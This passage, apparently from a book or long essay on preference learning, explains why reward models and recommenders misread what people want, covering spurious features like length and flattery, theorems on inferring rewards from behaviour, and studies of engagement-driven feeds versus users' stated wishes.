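### Long answers and good answers

A reward model can also learn a pattern that holds in its training data but fails elsewhere. Suppose people prefer complete answers, and complete answers are usually longer. A model trained on their comparisons may learn to reward completeness, length or a mixture of the two, any of which would predict the comparisons well. But these models would score an answer differently if it were long because it repeated itself.

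Causal confusion occurs when a model mistakes something that merely accompanies the cause of a choice for the cause itself. Tien and colleagues (2023) studied it in rewards learned from comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites that study among several that found that many different reward functions can explain the same comparisons. As with the red bus, collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not establish which reward function is right.

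*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested what reward models respond to by changing one feature of an answer at a time. A language model rewrote answers to be longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of reward models and of chatbots used as judges.

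The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39 percent of cases on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time, but for lists they disagreed in only about 15 percent of cases. They chose the list nearly 90 percent of the time, but people usually liked the lists too, so a preference for a superficial feature is not always a mistake.

The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54 percent of the time. Those answers may have been better in other ways. In the rewritten pairs, where little else differed, the five features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and positively with a reward model's choices (0.36).

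As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as the worse answer. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the models did about as well as before on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Other researchers change the reward model itself. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates features that should affect the score from those that should not, and reports that scores then depend much less on length and flattery. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts selected artificial neurons while the model scores an answer. But as *DynaCF* (2026) points out, many remedies deal only with features that someone has listed in advance.

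Removing one such feature can make a chatbot rely more on another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot with a reward model and compared four runs without a length penalty to four runs with a strong one. The penalty subtracted points for every word or part of a word in the chatbot's answers.

| | No length penalty | Strong length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
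| Confidence the chatbot expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made the chatbot's answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less often right. The chatbot's score on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty had worked. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt, which take extra words, and that reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway.

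This failure is hard to detect with an ordinary test of a reward model, which uses a fixed set of answers. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot may start writing high-scoring answers that are unlike any in the test. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated only from a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful remedy from one that moves the problem to another feature, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. They recommend training at least two different chatbots with the corrected reward model and checking the chatbots' answers for correctness, length, confidence and flattery. They reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

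## Can behaviour alone settle what someone wants?

Better data can resolve some ambiguities. An observer can learn whether commuters care about colour by watching them in a town with two bus lines, and whether Nadia likes quiet or water by watching her rides in several towns. An observer with a complete record of what Nadia would do in every situation she could face could predict her perfectly, but would that observer also know what she wants?

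If preferences were just patterns in choices, a complete record of someone's choices would contain every preference they have. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes this claim as the core of the theory and argues against reviving it. Two older objections suggest that an observer cannot interpret the pattern without information from outside the record.

### Manners and beliefs

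The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who would like an apple but takes nothing when only one is left in the fruit bowl, because taking the last one would be rude. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. So he chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, which breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference. His choices still make sense, because he wants both to have an apple and to be polite. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's goals, values or norms.

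One reply is that "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options, so the guest never reversed his ranking. But an observer could excuse any inconsistency this way, for example by treating tea on Monday and tea on Tuesday as different drinks, so somebody has to decide which differences matter to the guest. Another reply is to apply the consistency conditions only when a change in the menu gives the person no new information about how desirable the options are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* responds that it is unclear how to identify these cases without relying on conditions of the same kind.

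The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Nadia orders green tea because she wants to sleep and wrongly thinks it contains no caffeine. Someone who wants to stay awake, and knows it contains caffeine, will order the same drink. Any choice can fit any preference, given suitable beliefs. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman recommended abandoning the notion of revealed preference altogether. He thinks economists are right to want testable theories, but that this does not require them to avoid all mention of people's states of mind.

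An observer might also try to infer Nadia's beliefs from her behaviour, by offering her 10 euros if she correctly guesses whether green tea contains caffeine. Her guess reveals her belief only if she wants the money, which is itself a preference. *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* goes further, arguing that choices would not reveal preferences even if we knew the person's beliefs, because beliefs and preferences together do not determine a choice.

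### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π covering every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if

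p(R) = π

The observer knows the person's policy π completely and has to work out the planner p and the reward function R. The theorem is that every reward function is compatible with π under some planner. To prove it, take a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the behaviour does not rule out any reward function. Watching the person in more situations would not help, because π already covers all of them.

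Suppose Omar always chooses tea over coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three odd explanations that fit any behaviour, including his.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What Omar would be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does what Omar does, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | He wants nothing and takes tea mechanically |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | He wants to do exactly what he does |
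| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | He dislikes tea and always picks what he wants least |

All three explanations predict tea every time. But an assistant trying to give Omar what he wants could bring him anything under the first, would bring tea under the second, and coffee under the third. The second, greedy explanation sounds sensible, but it gives the wrong answer when Omar makes a mistake. If he once put salt in his tea because he took it for sugar, the explanation implies that he wanted salt.

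Caution doesn't solve the assistant's problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible one. Suppose Omar's rewards might be 1 for tea and −1 for coffee, or the reverse. If the assistant always brings tea and Omar prefers coffee, he gets −1 instead of 1, which is the worst possible shortfall of 2. If it tosses a coin, he gets 0 on average instead of 1, a shortfall of 1 whichever drink he prefers.

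### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the shortest program for Omar's whole policy is 1,000,000 bits long and the instruction to apply a planner to a reward function takes 100 bits. Any compatible pair must then take at least 999,900 bits, because the pair and the instruction together produce the policy. The indifferent planner with zero reward is little more than the policy itself and might take 1,000,200 bits, so it is close to the shortest possible explanation. The other two odd pairs are also close to it. The explanation Omar's friends would accept might take 1,050,000 bits, because it has to include his policy and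 also specify which of his actions are mistakes.

One weakness of the argument is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation of Omar is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign have short programs, but there is no settled definition of "reasonable".

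They also conjecture, but have not proved, that the correct explanation is long. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds, which suggests that the policy alone does not determine the answer. These are good reasons to expect a long explanation, but someone might still find a short one.

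Finding one would not solve the whole problem. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct pair, and have the planner reverse the signs again before it acts, the behaviour is the same and the program is only a few bits longer. But under the new pair, Omar wants to avoid everything he wants under the correct one. We therefore cannot use simplicity to tell the two explanations apart, however short the correct one is.

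None of this matters to a system that only has to predict Omar, since it can use π directly. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a system that is supposed to help. The "easy" version of the problem allows unlimited computing power and unlimited data on human behaviour. Even then, a system that copies a person will copy their mistakes. To do better, it needs to know which actions were mistakes, which the data don't label. Christiano therefore recommends theoretical work on this difficulty alongside practical experiments.

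### Assumptions that people share

People routinely work out what others want, so they must be relying on beliefs beyond what behaviour and a preference for simple explanations provide. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions. They concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they cannot be learned from observation alone.

Armstrong develops this reply in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and want to lose to him. We would normally find out by watching how she responds when he flirts with her, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. The theorem still allows an Alice who wants love but acts in every situation exactly as if she wanted money. We ignore this possibility because no human we know of is like that. Armstrong therefore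 describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People's assumptions about each other are quite similar, and an AI system could adopt them.

In the comments on the post, a critic objected that the system would first have to learn these assumptions from people, who also misjudge each other. If I think you want money, the system has to work out whether I am right, which is the original problem again. Armstrong agreed that learning the assumptions is no easier than learning preferences, but did not consider either impossible.

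Agreement between people also has limits. Shared assumptions may be enough to rule out absurd explanations but not to decide between two plausible ones. Most of us would reject the idea that Omar wants the opposite of everything he chooses, but the people who judged the walks to the doughnut shop and the vegetarian café were almost evenly split over what the walker preferred.

Armstrong's other suggestion is to examine a person's internal processes. Two programs can produce the same outputs through different internal steps, which may justify attributing different preferences to them. In people, Armstrong would look for the mental models they form of a situation and the outcomes they label as better or worse. The theorem doesn't apply to this approach, because it uses more than behaviour. But it still requires an assumption about which labels count, since when Nadia imagines what Omar would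 like, her brain represents his preferences as well as her own. The critic raised a similar case and doubted that neuroscience was close to identifying such models, but considered this the most promising approach to learning values.

### What uncertain choices reveal

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) proved in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that preferences are in some cases easier to infer when people are unsure of the facts.

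Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who is not having one has a cost of c, and failing to treat someone who is has a cost of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treatment has an expected cost of c(1 − q) and no treatment has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. The first is no larger than the second whenever

q ≥ c

so a doctor who minimises expected cost treats every patient whose probability is at least c. Suppose a doctor treats patients at 30 percent and sends them home at 20 percent. Then c lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and the doctor considers a missed heart attack between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. If every patient's probability were either 0 or 100 percent, all doctors would make the same decisions, and nobody could learn c from them.

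If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, Laidlaw and Russell's formula implies that 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. Under further conditions, the method also works for a doctor who ignores some of the test results but makes the best use of the rest.

This result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because Laidlaw and Russell restrict the planner. They assume that the doctor minimises expected cost, at least among the rules the doctor considers, and that a correct decision is always better than a wrong one. The second assumption excludes a doctor who wants patients to die and is bad at bringing it about. They also assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor's rule is suited to those probabilities. If a doctor overestimates every risk by a factor of two and treats when the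 risk seems to be 30 percent, the true risk at that point is 15 percent. An observer using the method would infer that this doctor considers a missed heart attack nearly six times as bad as unnecessary treatment, when the true figure is 2.3.

A known bias can make a person easier to interpret. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a situation in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing which it is. An observer who knows about the optimism learns more from this person than from the rational one.

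### Learning the biases from data

If nobody can list all human biases in advance, perhaps software can learn from behaviour how people plan, including their biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests this idea and gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take will infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who instead attributes the delay to a bias towards short-term rewards may infer that the student enjoys writing all night.

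Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that some assumptions are necessary, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This still allows the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks or that the person is close to a perfect planner.

They tested the idea on simulated agents that moved around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some agents planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or subject to temptation. A neural network learned how each agent planned, and the software inferred the rewards. They then calculated how much of the maximum reward an assistant would earn for the agent by acting on the inferred rewards. Averaged over 12 kinds of agent, the assistant earned 67 percent if the software assumed perfect planning and 80 percent if it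 assumed random slips. The assistant earned 90 percent if the software learned how the agent planned by using tasks with known rewards, and 86 percent if it started from a model of perfect planning and adjusted it.

They also measured how well each method predicted the agent's moves after the walls in the grid had changed. These are the results for an agent that planned perfectly:

| How the software got its planner | Moves predicted correctly | Share of the maximum reward earned |
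|---|---|---|
| Learned it together with the rewards, from an arbitrary start | 72% | 3% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 64% | 89% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 62% | 87% |
| Used an exact formula for near-perfect planning | 26% | 98% |

The method that predicted the agent's moves best was almost useless for helping it, while the one that predicted worst was the most helpful. Several moves are often equally good, so even software with the right goal has trouble predicting which one the agent will choose. But the first row is a direct example of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The learned planner and rewards together predicted well, even in grids with new walls, but the rewards alone had almost nothing to do with what the agent wanted.

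Shah and colleagues considered their findings mixed. Learning the bias was better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact formula, and this inaccuracy often outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The agents were also much simpler than people, whose biases may differ from one kind of task to another.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

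In practice, researchers choose a planner that seems realistic and hope that small errors in it do little harm. Steinhardt and Evans describe in an essay how such errors can distort the result. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, software that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, the software will infer that they like resetting them.

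Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a person who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last possible day. One model assumed that she planned well apart from random slips. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally wrote the paper, the model treated her whole record as random slips, and the probability returned roughly to its initial value. A second model allowed for the discounting bias that leads people to put off unpleasant work, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

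A model can predict someone's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about what she wants. Suppose she does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could be right on all 100, but it may be right on fewer than 99 if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues the goal. Choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the one that is wrong about what she wants.

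Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, under the logit rule and many similar ones, reward functions that rank everything in opposite order can lead to almost identical behaviour. For example, if tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee to Nadia, she chooses it 50.25 percent of the time, and if it is worth 0.01 less, she chooses it 49.75 percent of the time. A tiny error in the record can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The reversal would hardly matter if Nadia barely cared which she drank, but she could make the same choices if she cared a great deal and chose very erratically, because choices do not separate the strength of a preference from the noise.

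A slightly wrong discount rate can have equally serious effects. Suppose Nadia turns down an offer because it is worth −1 to her today and nothing afterwards. She values tomorrow's rewards at 91 percent of today's, but the observer assumes 90 percent. Under that assumption, her true reward is indistinguishable from −901 today and +1,000 tomorrow, because −901 + 0.90 × 1,000 is also −1. At her actual discount rate, that alternative would be worth +9, and an assistant that acted on it would accept the offer for her. Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount rate, however small, can produce an inferred reward that is nearly unrelated to the true one. The same holds for an error about how actions lead to outcomes. However, a wrong assumption about the amount of noise in the logit rule does not change the inferred ranking.

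These are worst cases. Few analysts would consider a reward of −901 followed by +1,000, and Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such reward functions in advance might avoid some of the problem. The analyst would then have to be sure that the person's true reward function is not among those excluded.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also found that a tiny error in the model of the person can lead to a huge error in the reward, but their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happened to record, which is unlikely to occur naturally. Under an additional condition, they proved that

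average squared error in the reward ≤ constant × average error in the model of the person

so that improving the model steadily lowers the limit on the error. Roughly, the condition is that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will never switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. It sounds harmless, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

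The researchers then collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the researchers gradually changed their model of the player from a near-perfect one to one closer to how these people played.

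Skalse and Abate object that the theorem assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object that it measures error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, because two functions with very small numbers can be close together and still rank everything in opposite ways. This second objection is weaker against the Lunar Lander experiment, where the unknown reward was a single number, the horizontal position of the landing pad. But the researchers also assumed that the players were trying to land on the pad, so they only had to infer its position from the data.

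## What if people do not want what they choose?

A recommender trained on clicks relies on the assumption that people generally click on what they want to see. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) question this with the example of a fictional smart pantry that records what its owner eats and orders more of it.

Suppose Nadia buys one. She never runs out of milk, and the pantry sometimes orders samples of food she had never heard of and turns out to like. But Nadia can't stop eating crisps when a bag is in front of her, so she used to buy only a few small bags. Since she finishes every bag, the pantry starts ordering large ones, and then more of them. She ends up eating far more crisps than she wants to, and no longer knows whether the pantry is worth having.

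The mistake is to treat what Nadia eats as what she wants to eat. The pantry correctly predicts that she will eat the crisps, and its manufacturer doesn't profit from them, because in this example it earns money only if owners like their pantry enough to buy another or recommend it to friends.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem, a task where the goal is to infer a mental state from behaviour because the data don't record it directly. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's crew measures how long a sound takes to return in order to work out how far away an object is. The crew can convert time into distance because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Without that knowledge, more echoes would not help. Similarly, more data on Nadia's meals will improve the forecast of what she eats without showing which meals she regrets.

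Psychologists know less about how people's preferences relate to their behaviour than physicists know about sound. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, psychological theories mostly predict the direction of an effect, for example that people rely more on stereotypes when they act without thinking. To correct for such an effect in a record of behaviour, an analyst also needs to know its size.

The same problem arises when software copies experts. Developers train software to read X-rays on radiologists' diagnoses, although they want it to learn the radiologists' best judgement. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, but developers rarely record how long each radiologist had been working. Software trained on baseball umpires' decisions would also learn their mistakes. Umpires tend to call strikes in an irregular oval,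 while the rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle. Anyone can check those calls against the rulebook, but there is no similar standard for how many crisps Nadia wants.

### A model of staying too long

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled this idea mathematically for someone looking through posts or videos. An impulsive process, system 1, makes some of her decisions, and a reflective one, system 2, makes the rest. The model counts system 2's preferences as her actual preferences. It also assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from trying to sell advertisements.

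| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item to her while she still wants to be there |
| W | Value of what she could otherwise do in the time an item takes |
| q | Chance, after each item, that she still wants more |
| p | Chance that an item is so tempting that she goes on to the next one without thinking |

A visit has two phases. In the first, she wants to be there. Since she has had enough with probability 1 − q after each item, this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item gives her a net benefit of v − W. She then leaves, unless the item she has just seen tempts her on to another, which may tempt her on to yet another. This second phase adds p/(1 − p) items on average. They are worth nothing to her, and each costs her W. Adding up the two phases gives

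expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, she stays away, and both her session length and her utility are zero. The model therefore assumes that she can foresee how a visit will usually go, as Beth did when she took the detour around the doughnut shop.

The table shows what happens when v is 2 and W is 1.

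| Content | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tempting | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tempting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As tempting as she will accept | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Too tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| Not tempting, but interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Raising p from 0 to 5/6 doubles the average session from 5 items to 10 and cuts her utility from 5 to 0. Raising q to 0.9 also doubles the session, but it doubles her utility as well. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these two changes apart.

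Recording how often each session length occurs would not solve this, because swapping p and q can change her utility without changing any of those frequencies. For example, her utility is 2 when q is 0.8 and p is 0.75, but 0 when the two values are swapped.

The model also explains why heavy users sometimes quit abruptly. As the platform makes its content more tempting, a user's utility falls, but her sessions get longer, which looks like success. When her utility drops below zero, she goes "cold turkey" and stops visiting.

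Some temptation can still be worth having. Suppose more tempting items are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + p, while q stays at 0.8. Her utility then rises from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, where the average session is 6.2 items. It then falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.9, where the average session is 14.5 items. A platform that maximised session length would choose this higher value of p.

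Session length can be a poor measure of utility even without temptation. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching when a short one would have taught her as much. If v is 1.2, q is 0.9 and p is 0, the average session is 10 items, but her utility is only 2. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that maximising engagement nearly maximises utility if no content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

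The model treats items as independent and leaves out habits, which may contribute a lot to overuse. It shows how engagement and satisfaction could diverge, but experiments are needed to test whether they do on real platforms.

### Quick choices and careful ones

If people's automatic choices differ from what they want, software trained on those choices should serve them worse than software trained on careful ones. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this using people's tendency to favour their own group, which earlier research had found to be stronger in quick decisions.

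In their first experiment, 981 Americans each chose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger whose name suggested a race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the names were unrelated to the films. Some participants had five minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds, and others had 15 minutes and a slower clock.

Participants in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. With more time, the difference was 1.4 points. This pattern did not appear in a second experiment with 753 white men. The difference was 0.5 points when participants were in a hurry and 0.8 points when they had more time, and either could have been due to chance.

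For each experiment, the researchers then trained one recommender on hurried choices and another on unhurried choices. In the first experiment, the hurried-choice recommender ranked films from a participant's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the unhurried-choice recommender ranked them about one place higher. In the second, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9 places. The recommenders' bias may have been easier to detect than the participants' own because a recommender can turn a slight difference in predicted choices into a large difference in rank. But hurry did not increase the bias in participants' choices in the second experiment, so it is harder to attribute the gap between that experiment's recommenders to hurry.

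Agan and colleagues also examined two systems on Facebook. The News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly. "People You May Know" suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, respondents reported thinking more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post.

Over video calls, 662 American users shared their screens while assistants noted the order of the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each poster. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post, from 1 ("can skip") to 7. Among posts with equal ratings, those by people of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher on average. The researchers detected no such difference in friend suggestions, which 436 of the users rated by how familiar the person was, and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places.

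They repeated the study with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. Posts by people of the user's own religion ranked 1.11 places higher. The difference for friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, although with so few users it could have been as large as 0.84.

The American users rated posts from their own group and from others about equally. They might have wanted to appear unprejudiced, but the researchers had not told them what the study was about, and none of the 50 participants asked to guess mentioned race. The researchers also recorded the last ten posts that each of 104 users had reacted to or commented on.

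| Ten posts per user | Share by people of the user's own race |
|---|---|
| Those the user most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| Those at the top of the News Feed | 50.5% |
| Those the user had last reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

We would expect this if the News Feed learned from reactions that favour a person's own group more than the person's considered wishes do. But a shift of about one place in 60 is small, and the two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how carefully people decide. The two sets of ratings are also not fully comparable, because knowing someone well is different from wanting to add them as a friend. Agan and colleagues describe the Facebook results as suggestive.

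### What Twitter users said they wanted

A more direct test is to ask people whether they want what a platform has selected for them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports such a test, run in February 2023 with 806 users of Twitter, now X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said of each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

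Overall, readers liked the engagement ranking's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much the answers typically vary.) But they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and made readers angrier, by 0.37.

On the whole, engagement was a fair guide to what these users wanted, though it failed by a modest amount for one kind of content. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the engagement ranking than with a chronological one, so a company that measured only time would not have noticed the failure.

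Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed that ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers. It contained less anger and fewer partisan tweets than the engagement ranking, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

On Facebook, people's stated wishes had shown little favouritism by race. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, asking people to reflect will not remove it. They also tried ranking less hostile tweets above more hostile ones when a person had rated them equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without adding more from the reader's own side. However, the ranking then reflects a goal the researchers chose as well as what users said they wanted.

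The feed could draw from only about 20 tweets, and the engagement ranking had selected half of them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and judging tweets one by one in a survey is very different from scrolling past them.

### Small surveys, large records

Platforms can't ask everyone about everything. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small survey to learn how behaviour relates to what people want, then applying the result to a much larger record of behaviour. For example, a survey might find that 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of crisps a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less. The pantry could then order differently for other owners of similar ages without asking them.

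Agan and colleagues describe a way to do this in a feed. For people who have answered a survey and used the feed, the platform measures the gap between what they said they wanted and what they clicked on. It learns to predict this gap from features of the user and the post, then adds the predicted gap to the post's usual score.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and Nadia's behaviour gives an angry post about parking rules a score of 0.30 and a friend's holiday photo 0.25. In the survey, people like her wanted angry local posts 0.12 less than their clicks implied, and holiday photos 0.03 more. Correcting for this lowers the parking post to 0.18 and raises the photo to 0.28, so the photo now ranks first, even though Nadia did not take the survey herself.

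In January 2026, Meta described a system of this kind for Facebook Reels, its short-video service. The system asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Meta converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them. The small model uses the main recommender's predictions about likes, viewing time and so on as inputs, so it can estimate an answer for viewers who have never seen the survey. The system then moves a video up a little in the ranking if the estimate is high, and down if it is low.

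| Measure | What it means | Earlier rule | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of predicted matches that viewers also called matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Share of viewers' matches that the system found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that were correct | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Meta reports that in a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings became 5.4 percent more common and low ones 6.8 percent less common, while total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. These results suggest that viewers could report something that clicks and viewing time had missed. However, more than a third of the videos the new model labels as matches do not match viewers' interests.

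Satisfaction and engagement rose together in this test, as they do in the session-length model when content gets better. But viewers rate only one video at a time in the survey. Nadia could truthfully say that every video matched her interests and still wish she had stopped an hour ago.

When people rate how well a video matches their interests, the rating doesn't show why they gave it. Nadia may give 5 out of 5 to a video about repairing bicycle chains because her own chain is broken, and have no use for another once she has fixed it. Survey answers also reflect people's mistakes about themselves.

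### Signals within behaviour

Some actions are more deliberate than others. Clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it to the end or commenting on it, so a platform could give more weight to reading and commenting. If people click on a certain kind of post much more often than they finish it, that is a sign that it tempts them.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a less biased measure is still biased. Suppose that a preference for one's own group raises clicks by 10 percent and comments, which take more thought, by 6 percent. The platform has no record of fully considered choices, so without a theory of how the bias changes, it cannot tell whether the effect would shrink to zero with more thought or level off at 5 percent. Effort is also an unreliable guide to what people want, since a person may put a lot of thought into an angry reply.

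Another approach is to trust one explicit signal and use it to interpret the rest. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, applied this to data on millions of Twitter users. Few people press a button such as "don't show me this", but pressing it is strong evidence that they did not value the post. The model compares this signal with likes, clicks and replies to estimate how much each of them indicates about value. The only assumption needed is that people use the button sensibly.

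*Return visits* are a third possible signal, because people usually give more thought to opening an app than to watching the next video. For example, in the session-length model, suppose v is 2 and q is 0.8 for everyone, but W varies evenly between 1 and 2 because some people have better things to do than others.

| Temptation (p) | Items per visit | Share of people who visit | Total items per 100 people |
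|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 67% | 400 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 25% | 200 |

Visits get longer as temptation increases, but fewer people come. If a platform's operators measured only the length of visits, they would think their users were happier. They would notice the problem if they also counted visitors.

Milli and colleagues cite a recommender, designed by Agarwal and colleagues, that uses the timing of return visits to estimate whether its suggestions suit people's reflective preferences. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) similarly models people as using a service more often if they get enough utility from it and less often if they do not. In the model, long use also reduces their interest, so suggesting a break may keep them coming back. Break reminders could also help identify impulsive use, since users who leave as soon as one appears were probably staying on impulse.

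People may also return out of habit, or because a friend sent them a link. Milli and colleagues expected Twitter's engagement ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for whether users come back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

### Allowing for temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, built temptation into the recommender itself. They give each item two values for each user. Enrichment is what the user gets out of it, and temptation is its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest

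choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

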